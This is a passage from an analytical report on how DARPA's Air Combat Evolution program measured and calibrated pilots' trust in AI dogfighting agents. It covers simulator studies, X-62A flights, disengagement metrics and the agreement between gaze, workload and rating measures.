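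P_trust can't be observed directly, so the pothole experiment used people's actions instead. Someone who presses "Auto" presumably thinks the drone is the better inspector. If so, the first half of the over-trust condition is true, whatever the exact percentage.

The inference works because the program required a choice at every checkpoint, but an ACE pilot is never asked to choose. The agent is already flying when it starts losing the fight, and a pilot who leaves it on may have decided that it flies better than they do, or may not have looked up. The rule treats both cases the same, although the first pilot needs information about the agent and the second needs a prompt to look outside.

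Gaze and heart signals were supposed to fill this gap. They register changes between one choice and the next, but they aren't probabilities. A pilot who spends 30 percent of the time checking on the agent doesn't necessarily give it a 70 percent chance of winning. To use such a measure in the rule, SoarTech would have had to learn from data what value corresponds to a pilot's belief that the agent is better at the task than they are, and that value would probably differ between pilots.

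Time adds to the difficulty. The pothole program warned people only after they had relied on the unreliable drone at the current checkpoint and at least one of the two before it. Okamura and Yamada estimated that an automatic inspection and the flight to the next checkpoint together took about 20 seconds. Waiting that long prevents needless warnings about potholes, but in a dogfight it would use up two-thirds of the period that SoarTech's win estimate covered.

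### An attention aid in live flight

Smith and Schnell's approach may avoid some of these estimates. They start from the pilot's need to divide attention between monitoring the autonomy for safety and doing everything else. In their January 2026 paper, they describe a "novel attention calibration system" and test it in live combat manoeuvres, again with simulated autonomy.

The pilots did non-flying tasks in the combat scenario with and without the attention system. The researchers recorded eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

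These results are the only public evidence from ACE-funded work that an aid changed pilots' trust in live flight. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because the public abstract doesn't give the number of participants, the size of any of the three effects, or the order in which pilots flew with and without the system. If everyone flew without it first, practice alone could have improved their performance and lowered their workload by the time they flew with it.

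The abstract also does not describe how the system chose where a pilot should look or how it prompted the pilot to look there. Any such system needs data on where the pilot is looking, which the gaze and head measurements could provide. It also needs a standard for where the pilot should be looking, which is harder to define.

One simple standard would be a time limit between looks at the fight, such as eight seconds while the agent is offensive and three seconds while it is defensive. If the agent went from offensive to defensive when the pilot had been reading the mission display for five seconds, the system would prompt the pilot immediately. A fixed eight-second limit would be easier to build because it requires no information about the fight, but it would prompt the pilot just as often when the agent was doing well as when it was about to lose. Limits that change with the fight depend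 on the same assessments that SoarTech found hard to get from the agents' developers.

It is encouraging that all three results improved together, because a system that just prompted pilots to watch the agent more would probably take time from their other tasks and make them busier. The system tested may have removed unnecessary looks, or saved pilots the effort of remembering when they last checked. But it could also have improved task scores and reduced strain by drawing their eyes away from the fight. Ruling this out would require evidence that pilots still noticed the agent's mistakes, which the abstract does not report.

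### Whether higher trust was better trust

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. Smith and Schnell's abstract reports none, so it doesn't show whether the rise in trust was an improvement for pilots who had trusted a good agent too little, or whether the system led pilots whose trust had been about right to trust it too much.

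The rise could also have had more than one cause. The aid directed pilots' attention to the fight at important moments, which may have let them see for themselves that the agent flew well. Alternatively, the pilots may have begun to trust the aid. Someone who expects a prompt whenever there's trouble can be comfortable with a mediocre agent, just as a driver may relax about changing lanes in a car with blind-spot warnings. That comfort is reasonable while the prompts are reliable but dangerous if they fail. Asking pilots to rate the agent and the aid separately would help distinguish these explanations.

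A stronger test would change how good the agent is. The simulated autonomy makes this fairly easy, because the safety pilot could fly planned errors within safe limits, such as turning the wrong way and letting the opponent in behind. Each evaluation pilot would fly with a reliable and an unreliable agent, with and without the aid. Average trust ratings out of ten might then look like this:

| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
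|---|---|---|
| **Without the aid** | 6 | 5 |
| **With an aid that only raises trust** | 8 | 7 |
| **With an aid that calibrates trust** | 8 | 3 |

In an experiment that used only reliable agents, trust would rise from 6 to 8 with either aid, and researchers could not tell the two apart. Averaging over both agents would be misleading, because the average rises from 5.5 to 7.5 with the aid that only raises trust and stays at 5.5 with the one that calibrates it. A researcher looking for higher trust would therefore choose the wrong aid.

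*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a similar simulator experiment outside ACE. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. For each of five possible targets in a mission, the system combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent indicated a real target rather than a decoy. In some missions the scores were misleading. Participants could check them against each drone's own readings, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right. Throughout the mission, they rated their trust on a five-point scale, using a tablet that blinked if they went 45 seconds without answering.

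Trust averaged 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad or initially bad ones. People also followed the system's advice more in the first set of missions. So trust can follow reliability fairly well without an aid if people quickly find out whether the system was right. A calibration aid would need to widen the difference in trust between good and bad recommendations, or create one where feedback comes too late.

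The same experiment suggests that a flight test should check whether pilots' trust changes when an agent's accuracy does. Accuracy early in a mission seemed to set people's trust, which did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through. This finding needs some caution because the paper's text contradicts its table of mission designs on which mission was inaccurate throughout and which started well and then got worse. If the finding holds up, a pilot whose agent wins the first few exchanges might keep trusting it after it meets an opponent it cannot handle.

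Smith and Schnell's aid could be tested on that problem. The safety pilot would fly well for the first minute of a vignette and badly for the second, and do the reverse in other vignettes. The researchers would measure how long each pilot took to look up more often or take over after the agent got worse, and how long to return to the mission after it got better. If the aid calibrates trust, it should shorten both delays. If it only makes pilots more comfortable, they will return to the mission sooner but take as long as they would without it, or longer, to notice that the agent has started to lose.

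## Building trust by stages from simulation to full-scale jets

SoarTech's displays and Smith and Schnell's attention aid were meant to change a pilot's trust during a fight. ACE also tried to build trust more slowly, by having agents perform well on one platform before moving them to a more realistic one. In his March 2021 slides, Javorsek called this maintaining "the custody of trust", a phrase that echoes "chain of custody", the unbroken record of who has held a piece of evidence. The stages on the slide are computer simulation, commercial drones, the L-39 jet trainer and finally the F-16D, a two-seat fighter. An agent's good record at each stage gives people a reason to trust it at the next.

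A successful stage may show that the agent performs well, or it may improve the opinion of those who watched, from generals to squadron pilots. It may also show that a pilot aboard has calibrated trust, meaning that the pilot leaves the agent on when it is the better choice and takes over when it isn't. Good performance makes the other two outcomes more likely but doesn't guarantee either, and researchers need different data to measure each of the three.

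### How the plan changed

As of November 2020, DARPA planned to test the agents in simulation, then on subscale uncrewed aircraft in less than a year, and then on full-scale aircraft in 2023. The subscale aircraft were to include propeller-driven and jet-powered models, according to The War Zone's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In Digital Dogfights*. For the full-scale stage, Calspan had a four-year, $14.1 million contract to modify up to four L-39s, as Host reported in *US DARPA awards Calspan contract for Air Combat Evolution*.

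The L-39 stage mattered for trust because it would have combined the program's work on AI dogfighting with its measurement of pilots' responses. Janes' *Pentagon plans AI dogfight competition with full-scale aircraft starting in late 2022* reported that pilots would do battle management while agents flew the dogfights, and that sensors would measure the pilots' attention and stress. The Iowa trust flights had the same design, except that a safety pilot acted out the software's choices.

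| Platform | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | From 2020 | AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, two-against-one fights in early 2021 |
| **Subscale aircraft** | Late 2021 | DARPA skipped the phase |
| **L-39** | October 2022, later moved to late 2023 and 2024 | Data-gathering flights in 2021 |
| **Modified F-16Ds** | Third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2024 | Lockheed Martin won the contract in September 2022 |
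| **X-62A** | Not in the November 2020 plan | First agent flights in December 2022, dogfights in September 2023 |

The L-39 work did begin, as Sue Halpern described in a *New Yorker* article that Low (2022) reposted as *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. A pilot took an L-39 over Lake Ontario 20 times, flying turns and rolls that engineers had planned in advance so that they could model how the aircraft responds. An agent needs such a model because the same stick movement produces a different turn at a different speed. At the time, DARPA still planned a live dogfight among four L-39s in 2024.

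On 1 February 2022, however, DARPA asked industry to modify two F-16Ds for autonomous dogfighting and trust research. The solicitation neither mentions the L-39s nor gives a reason for the new aircraft. One likely reason is that the agents had learned to fight in simulated F-16s, so using real F-16s would reduce the difference between simulation and flight. Javorsek's slide had also already shown the F-16D as the step after the L-39. Shephard Media's *Air Combat Evolution programme progresses to next phase* reported that the new schedule ran from the third quarter of 2022 to the end of 2024.

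Lockheed Martin's contract for the work, recorded in HigherGov's *HR001122C0141*, covered aircraft that could carry both the dogfighting algorithms and the trust researchers' cockpit interfaces. It was expected to be completed in December 2023.

The agents flew a full-sized aircraft, the X-62A, before then. It is an older two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses because its flight controls can imitate other aircraft. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who had succeeded Javorsek as program manager, told DARPA that using it let the program skip the subscale phase, which saved "a year or more" and provided feedback from real flight. ACE still did at least some subscale work, either before or after that, since Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists live subscale aircraft among what the laboratory developed for the program.

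Skipping the small-drone stage did not necessarily weaken the evidence. Small drones carry no pilot and handle very differently from a fighter, so they would have shown little about whether a pilot could rely on an agent in an F-16. The safety pilot in the X-62A also provided some of the protection that a cheap, uncrewed aircraft would have.

### What the simulated fights could show

The AlphaDogfight Trials were good evidence that an agent could beat a pilot under particular conditions. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, said afterwards that the technology could think and react faster than humans "in a precise pristine environment". He said the agent would exploit positions that he avoided so as not to hit another aircraft. A simulated collision does no harm, so some of the agent's advantage may have come from risks that no pilot would accept in a real aircraft.

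The trials also changed opinions, or at least gave people a reason to. Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who was commentating for an online audience of about 5,000, said that fighter pilots "trust what works", and that the AI worked "in this limited area". His qualification was sensible, because he had seen an agent win but hadn't had to leave one flying while he did something else.

Hefron later said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations, but without rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The developers added such rules before live flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent with these limits may have to give up turns that helped the earlier version win. Trust based on the earlier wins would then partly be trust in software that was never used in live flight.

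In early 2021 the developers moved on to fights with two friendly F-16s against one enemy, using a missile as well as the gun. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* quotes Javorsek calling these fights an important step in building trust, because they let DARPA check whether an agent holds its fire when a friendly aircraft is in the way. This tests whether the software deserves trust and doesn't require measuring pilots.

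### A simulator trial of pilots' reliance

The simulation stage included a direct study of pilots. In May 2021, Halpern watched an Air National Guard pilot take part at the Iowa laboratory. He sat in "the bathtub", Schnell's name for a metal shell with F-16 controls, and wore a virtual-reality headset and electrodes on his chest. An agent flew the dogfight while the pilot played a simple video game in which eight blue aircraft had to shoot down eight red ones. An eye tracker recorded how often and for how long he looked up, and he could stop any fight by calling "paddle".

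The researchers had set up some of the fights for the pilot to win and others to put him in danger, without telling him which were which. This let them tell justified takeovers from unjustified ones. The nine-pilot flight experiment left that distinction to future work. Katharine Woodruff, a researcher working with SoarTech, told Halpern that most pilots trusted the agent when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and was deeply suspicious of the technology.

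The pilot Halpern observed was another exception. He stopped fights when he was in no immediate danger, including some in which his aircraft could have gained a good attacking position. He thought the autonomy "was cool" but wanted to find out what was too cautious and what would get him killed. One of Schnell's graduate students, who had helped design the trial, told him he would be the perfect example of someone they needed to influence, because the agent had been doing its job.

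Woodruff's summary is encouraging evidence of calibrated trust, but it comes from a member of the research team and doesn't include counts of pilots, fights or mistaken takeovers. Pilots also risked little by being cautious. When a pilot called "paddle", the fight ended and the computer reset, so he didn't have to fly out of the position or lose a real battle. In an aircraft, stopping too early or too late would have more serious consequences, and the trial can't show which of these changes would affect pilots more.

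### The X-62A flights and the people who watched them

DARPA's first flights in the X-62A, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems, but the agents' flying differed in some ways from the simulations. The developers then reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of code in total. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human at the controls. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other.

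The strongest public evidence from these fights concerns safety. An unnamed speaker in the program's video said the agents broke none of the training rules, which also set safety and ethical limits for human pilots. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists what the team had tested, including collision avoidance, the aircraft's flight limits and whether there was a clear path to fire. This is an advance on a simulator in which an agent could ignore the risk of breaking the aircraft.

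Hefron declined to say who won the mock dogfights, citing classification, so nobody outside the program can judge whether leaving an agent on was the better choice in a given fight. The absence of takeovers doesn't show that the agents fought well, because an agent could lose without endangering anyone, and the safety pilots would then have had no reason to take over.

Observers were impressed. Hefron, who rode along, told Aerospace America that the experience "wasn't terribly different" from flying with human students, because an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either. But instructors fly with students who aren't yet ready to fly unsupervised, so the comparison is only modest praise for the agent.

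Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on 3 May 2024. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, FlightGlobal reported. After landing, he told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, according to Slashdot's *AI-Operated F-16 Jet Carries Air Force Official Into 550-MPH Aerial Combat Test*. An hour of test manoeuvres could not have shown him whether the AI would make that decision well. Lee and See would call this a lack of functional specificity, because his confidence in how the agent flies had spread to its decisions about when to kill.

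Such opinions still matter in practice. Gen. Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots be completely satisfied with autonomous aircraft before the Air Force bought thousands of them, because otherwise the pilots would resist the technology. A run of safe flights may persuade people who will never take part in a trust experiment. Hefron also knew that early failures can cause lasting distrust. He told Halpern that test pilots had stayed wary of Auto-GCAS for years because it sometimes pulled up for no reason during testing.

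Kendall's view of human intervention also affects what "appropriate reliance" could mean. In December 2023 he said that a person might supervise an AI in air combat, "[but] if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act. Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies trust in technology, similarly told Halpern that an air bag would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval.

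If they are right, a pilot has to decide whether to rely on an agent mostly before the fight begins, so evidence from earlier stages would matter more than any alert in the cockpit. But a pilot with slow reactions can still make some useful takeovers. An agent might spend ten seconds flying into a bad position, which is long enough for someone watching to notice. Kendall's argument is strongest for aiming and last-moment turns, and weakest for a bad plan that unfolds slowly.

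### Javorsek's case for hours per disengagement

ACE borrowed a measure from self-driving cars to judge when an agent was ready for the next stage of testing. In 2021 Javorsek said the program was recording time per disengagement as "a major metric", Aerospace Testing International reported. If pilots take over 20 times in 100 hours of autonomous flight, the figure is five hours per disengagement.

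In his September 2022 slides, Javorsek uses this measure to argue for a much larger test program. He starts with car companies, which keep a human "on the loop", a driver who supervises and can take over. This lets them test an unfinished system on real roads, where every mile adds evidence about its performance and gives people experience with it. Companies release modest features first and add more as trust grows.

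He then compares what the two industries have for getting from partial to full automation. For the car companies, his slides list 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles. For the Air Force, they list no years, one aircraft (the X-62A) with two L-39s to come, and "very few" flight hours. He proposes equipping whole squadrons of ordinary crewed aircraft for autonomy testing and collecting thousands of hours. Pilots would start with assistance features such as Death Claw, which automates the last part of aiming the gun. The X-62A had tested Death Claw in 2017, under its earlier designation.

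To show how much testing proof can take, Javorsek cites a figure of 275 million miles from the research organisation RAND. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to give 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate was no worse than that of American drivers. The drivers' rate was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the analysis.

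Suppose that the cars' true rate is exactly the human one, λ deaths per mile, and that deaths happen independently. The probability of driving *n* miles without any is e^(−λ*n*). For 95 percent confidence, a clean record must have only a 5 percent chance of happening at that rate:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) ÷ λ

ln(20) is 2.996, and λ is 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000. Dividing one by the other gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive them, as RAND's report points out. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

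The same formula shows why Javorsek worried about having so few aircraft. Demonstrating a hypothetical standard of one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours would require ln(20) × 100,000, or about 300,000, flight hours without a fatal accident. At 300 hours a year per aircraft, that would take one aircraft 1,000 years and 100 aircraft ten years.

The figure of 275 million miles applies to deaths. Measuring hours per disengagement would take far less flying because takeovers are much more common. With 100 takeovers in 1,000 hours, the estimate is ten hours per disengagement, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 12 hours if takeovers are independent. This makes the metric practical, but a good figure doesn't prove that fatal accidents are rare, because a takeover from an awkward turn counts the same as one a second before a collision.

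The figure also depends on what the aircraft was doing. Suppose a squadron flies 100 hours with an agent on, five of them dogfighting, and its pilots take over ten times, always during dogfights. The squadron averages ten hours per takeover overall, but only half an hour in dogfights, the job DARPA cared about. Squadrons could improve the overall figure just by flying straight for longer, so DARPA would need to record the hours separately for each phase of flight.

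Javorsek acknowledges in his slides that trust won't grow through miles alone and that operators have to be engaged. Researchers would also need a record of when pilots should have taken over, as in the Iowa simulator trial, to tell whether the agent had improved or the pilots had become less watchful.

### How much 21 flights can prove

The X-62A made far fewer flights than Javorsek wanted. A similar calculation shows what a small number can establish. Imagine 21 independent flights, each with the same probability *p* that the pilot has to take over, and suppose that nobody does. The highest *p* that is still compatible with this at the 95 percent level satisfies

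(1 − *p*)^21 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

If none of the 21 flights needed a takeover, the upper bound on the takeover rate would be about 13 percent per flight. An agent that needed a takeover on one flight in eight would still have a 6 percent chance of completing all 21 without one. So 21 flights without a takeover would rule out a very unreliable agent, but the agent could still be too unreliable for a squadron to accept.

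This bound cannot be applied to the X-62A's 21 test flights, because the official account describes the use of the safety switch only for the dogfights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the team made its software changes "across 21 test flights" in total. He says the pilots never had to use the switch during "the dogfights", but does not say how many of those there were. DefenseScoop dates the 21 flights to between December 2022 and September 2023 and also limits the statement about the switch to the dogfights.

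Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the 21 missions came before the dogfights, and that Hefron said the pilots never had to take control from the AI during that run-up. If that is right, the count of takeovers and the count of flights cover the same flights, but this account is hard to reconcile with Kohler's total. Until someone establishes what the 21 flights were, the 13 percent bound doesn't apply to the official report. If the dogfights took up only five flights, for example, the bound for those would be 45 percent.

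Even a matching count would not suit the calculation well, because the flights were not repeated trials of a single agent. Several companies' agents took turns in the aircraft, sometimes within one flight, and the developers kept changing them. The phrase "did not have to" also does not rule out that pilots disengaged the AI for routine reasons. An hours-per-disengagement figure would need to exclude those cases or count them separately.

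Brett Darcey, the head of Heron Systems, which developed the AlphaDogfight champion, told Halpern that the agent had flown drones on 74 flights with no crashes. Assuming the flights were independent, the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 4 percent per flight. This is the developer's own claim and covers only crashes of small drones, so it supports basic reliability but is not evidence of how a pilot would behave in a fighter.

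### Where the trust data came from

DARPA planned to measure trust "in parallel" with experiments of increasing realism, according to its program page. In practice, the known trust data came from simulators, including the January 2023 Trust Capstone, and from the L-29 flights, where a safety pilot moved the controls. In February 2023, DARPA said trust-calibration flights in the X-62A would follow later that year. Those flights would have been the first to combine trust measurement with a real agent in the same aircraft.

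The April 2024 accounts of the X-62A flights give software changes, distances and safety results, but no measurements of pilots' trust. DARPA's current summary of ACE reports that the combat demonstrations continued in 2024, but it doesn't include trust results either. On this evidence, the program's most realistic stage demonstrated performance, but it can't show whether pilots who calmly watched the L-29's agent would have stayed calm with software moving the controls.

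The Belfer Center (2025), a security research centre at Harvard, credited ACE with showing that AI could become part of military aviation, but listed human trust among the remaining limitations. The trust results that Smith and Schnell published in January 2026 again came from flights with simulated autonomy.

Some of the work on full-scale aircraft also outlasted its schedule. According to HigherGov, Lockheed Martin's ACE contract was still open in August 2025, with an end date of August 2027. An open contract doesn't mean that anyone is flying trust experiments, but it is too early to call that part of the program finished.

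DARPA had meanwhile begun a successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), for fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that lessons from ACE will feed into AIR and into VENOM, an Air Force project that is converting more F-16s for autonomy tests. It also lists conditions the X-62A had not yet been tested with, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of DARPA's budget, describes AIR's F-16s as "human-on-the-loop" testbeds, so they will have someone aboard whose reliance on the agent researchers could measure. But that person won't be able to check the agent by watching the opponent through the window, as pilots in the L-29 could.

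## Where the measures agree and what they captured

ACE's researchers recorded takeovers, gaze, workload, pilots' ratings and performance on the mission task, and the published results mostly agree. Highland and colleagues report that takeovers, gaze and workload were consistent with the pilots' ratings. When Smith and Schnell added their attention aid, trust and task performance rose while workload fell. This agreement is useful evidence because the measures have different weaknesses. Politeness can distort a pilot's questionnaire answers but not the eye-tracking data, and a hard turn can raise a pilot's heart rate without changing the pilot's opinion of the agent.

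Even so, each measure can change for reasons other than trust:

| Measure | What researchers observe | What they infer | What else could cause it | What could tell the explanations apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeovers** | The pilot switches the autonomy off or takes the controls | The pilot has stopped relying on the agent | Impatience, curiosity, a safety rule | Gaze just before the takeover, and a rating just after it |
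| **Gaze** | The share of time the pilot spends watching the fight | The pilot doubts the agent | Habit, interest, spare time, duty | Mission score, ratings and later takeovers |
| **Workload** | Changes in the pilot's heart signal | Watching the agent is costing the pilot effort | A busy mission, hard turns, fear of the opponent | Gaze, which shows where the effort may be going |
| **Ratings** | The pilot's answers to questions | The pilot's attitude to the agent | The result of the last fight, loyalty to the project, a wish to seem calm | Gaze and takeovers in the same fight |
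| **Mission score** | How well the pilot does the mission task | The pilot has left the fight to the agent | Skill, practice, nausea, an easy task | Gaze, and the pilot's score when there is no dogfight |

A pilot who takes over after staring at the opponent for ten seconds was probably worried, but one who barely looks up before taking over and then rates the agent highly may just have wanted to fly.

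### How a hard fight can make the measures agree

Several measures can move together because the fight has become harder, even if the pilot's trust stays the same. Suppose a pilot's trust in the agent never changes across nine vignettes. In four of them, the opponent stays far away, and the pilot watches the fight 20 percent of the time, has a workload of 4 out of 10 and scores 90 on the mission. In the other five, the opponent comes close, and the pilot watches 50 percent of the time, has a workload of 7 and scores 70. Gaze on the fight and workload are then perfectly correlated with each other, and both rise as the mission score falls. If the pilot also rates the agent slightly lower after each close fight, the ratings will seem to confirm that the other measures track trust.

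Researchers can guard against this by comparing different pilots in the same vignette. If the pilots who watched most during one hard fight also gave the agent the lowest ratings, the fight's difficulty can't be the reason, because they all faced it. But live fights never repeat exactly, and such a comparison would have only nine data points in the experiment by Highland and colleagues. They don't say in their public abstract whether the agreement they found was between pilots, between vignettes or both.

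### A pilot who keeps looking outside

Gaze has the most rival explanations. Imagine a pilot who watches the fight for 45 percent of the time when the other pilots average 25 percent. By ACE's reasoning, this pilot trusts the agent less than the others do. Habit, interest, spare capacity and a sense of duty could all produce the same eye-tracking data, but they make different predictions about the other measures:

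| Why the pilot looks outside | Takeovers | Trust rating | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distrust** | More than other pilots, and earlier | Low | Low, because checking takes time |
| **Trained habit** | About average | Unrelated to the looking | Normal until the mission gets busy |
| **Interest in the fight** | Few | Average or high | Low when the fight is exciting |
| **Spare capacity** | Few | Average or high | High |
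| **Sense of duty** | Few, but prompt when there is real danger | Can be high | Somewhat low throughout |

Suppose a pilot spends nearly twice as long as the others looking outside at the agent, but never takes over, rates trust in the agent at six out of seven and does as well on the mission as anyone. Habit and spare capacity would explain this better than distrust, interest or duty. A pilot who looked outside that much out of distrust should fall behind on the mission because checking on the agent takes time, and the same is true of interest and duty. The lack of takeovers is only weak evidence against distrust, since even a wary pilot could complete nine vignettes without taking over.

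A busier mission would help separate those two explanations. Pilots who look outside because they have time to spare would look less and keep their scores up, while pilots who look outside from habit would keep looking and start to lose points. A flight in which the pilot knows a colleague is in control would test habit more directly. If the pilot still watches the fight 40 percent of the time, only the remaining five percentage points could be due to the agent.

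If the rating is still six but the mission score is poor, the pilot may be looking up out of interest, duty, or distrust they don't want to admit. The timing of the looks would help distinguish these. A distrustful pilot should look up most when the agent is in trouble or about to try something it has done badly before. An interested pilot would look up just as readily to see a good attack, and a dutiful one would probably check at regular intervals whatever was happening.

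Duty is a particularly likely explanation for pilots' gaze in ACE. The safety pilot was responsible for the flight, so the evaluation pilots had less reason to watch for danger than they would in a real fighter. But test pilots are there to evaluate the agent, and someone who expects to be asked about its flying has to watch it. Researchers who use an appropriateness scale like that of Lyons and colleagues alongside an eye tracker may therefore increase the gaze they are trying to interpret.

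Whether pilots choose to turn the autonomy on may also matter. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a study in which 24 Army aviators worked on several computer tasks at once. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to hand a task to the automation, and in others the software took it over automatically. When the handover was voluntary, the aviators did less unnecessary monitoring of the automated task and their reliance was better calibrated. Pilots in ACE's design don't have this choice, which may explain some of their monitoring. Letting them switch the agent on themselves would be an easy way to test this.

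### An attempt to read trust from gaze alone

*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) is the closest outside test of the gaze measure. It used recordings of people who directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths, which switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale about every 30 to 60 seconds, and the researchers analysed where participants had looked in the 30 seconds before each rating. Of the 31 people recruited, the researchers dropped six whose reported trust hardly varied and three who didn't follow instructions, leaving 22.

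When people reported high trust, their gaze settled on fewer areas of the screen than in periods of low trust, when it was more scattered. Gibbs and colleagues interpret the scattered gaze as checking up on the system. The finding supports the general idea behind ACE's cross-check ratio.

Predicting trust from gaze worked much less well than the accuracy figures suggest. The best model was right 76 percent of the time. It detected every report of low trust, and 76 percent of its "low" predictions were correct. Apart from rounding, these three figures can occur together only if the model predicted "low" every time and 76 percent of the reports were low. The other models were right 70 to 74 percent of the time, so always predicting "low" would have beaten them. Gibbs and colleagues nevertheless call gaze reliable for identifying trust.

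Even these programs needed earlier recordings of the person they were assessing, and a version trained on other people did not perform well. The researchers also found no significant relationship between trust and a pupil-based estimate of mental effort, which is another reason to be cautious about treating workload as a sign of distrust.

The difference in gaze patterns may carry over to ACE, but the scores can't, because these participants had everything they needed on one screen, while an L-29 pilot has to turn to follow an opponent across the sky. A cockpit system that inferred trust from gaze would also need to outperform a program that always gives the most common answer, and Highland and colleagues' abstract doesn't include that comparison.

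### When pilots' ratings don't match what they do

ACE used ratings as the standard for checking its other measures, so it matters whether ratings correspond to behaviour. The Army study by Ranes and colleagues, numbered as a 2026 technical report, is the clearest sign that they may not. Its 17 aviators averaged about 2,200 flying hours. In each of four trials on a desktop simulator, they simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored gauges and handled communications. They could give any of these tasks to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped.

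Neither of the trust questionnaires the aviators filled in predicted how long they used the automation, but the type of task did. Out of 68 trials, aviators handed over resource management unprompted in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

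This warning also applies to ACE, where the agent is already flying and a busy pilot can keep relying on it by doing nothing. Ranes and colleagues' aviators started with the automation off, and being busy led them to turn it on. In both cases, someone who is short of time will use the automation more, and researchers could mistake this for trust. Ranes and colleagues also found that using the automation 10 percent more was associated with a gain of about one point in task score, but the aviators didn't feel any less busy. The researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. If fighter pilots do the same, they may perform well on the mission and still have less attention to spare for the mission commander role than DARPA hoped.

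The lack of a correlation between aviators' general trust and their use of automation is less certain than these positive results. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 17 people would miss it about two times in three. Five-minute trials at a desk also do not show that trust would have no influence on a pilot whose aircraft might hit the ground.

In 2023, however, Beth Hartzler of CAE, which makes flight simulators and training systems, and four colleagues found some agreement between behavior and reported trust in the drone experiment that Gibbs and colleagues later used. Participants could accept a suggestion without reading it, check it first or reject it. They more often behaved in ways that indicate high trust when they had reported high trust.

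Timing may explain much of the disagreement. The drone operators gave a rating every minute or so while handling a series of suggestions from one system. The Army aviators gave one rating for five minutes of work on four different jobs. An aviator who was happy to automate tracking but not communications had to combine both opinions in a single score, which couldn't predict either choice very well.

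In CAE's F-16 simulator study, Scielzo and Lin used the same kind of running score with 28 participants, half of them military pilots. The score tracked the quality of the system's recommendations, but it had no significant correlation with how accurately people identified targets or how often they followed the advice. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless claim in their discussion that it was related to performance. Scores on a questionnaire given after each mission did correlate with accuracy (0.41) and with following advice (0.48).

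The questionnaire may have done better because people answered it after they knew how the mission had gone. Good recommendations would have raised both their trust and their accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that trusting people performed better. The two ways of asking about trust had a correlation of only 0.59, so they shared about 35 percent of their variation.

The heart data add little. Scielzo and Lin compared data from the 30 seconds before and after people learned whether a decision had been right to data from the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They had usable data only from the pilots, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. The comparison also can't show whether the heart responds differently to a system that people trust, because it was based only on when people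 learned the outcome of a decision.

CAE's method would be the easiest part of its work for ACE to borrow. An evaluation pilot in an L-29 isn't flying and already works at a mission display, so tapping a number from one to five between jobs seems feasible. The ratings would be close in time to the glances and takeovers that researchers want to explain. The drawback is a small extra task that keeps reminding pilots to think about whether they trust the agent. CAE paid for the study and created the scale, so an independent test would also be useful.

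### Flights in which software moved the controls

No one left the ground in the Army or CAE studies. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests by the Canadian company Ribbit, whose software could taxi, take off, cruise and land a small two-seat aeroplane. On some flights a safety pilot was aboard, and on others the pilot supervised from the ground. Afterwards, two test pilots and three engineers watched cockpit videos, looked at flight data and drew curves showing how much they had trusted the software, on a scale from 0 to 1.

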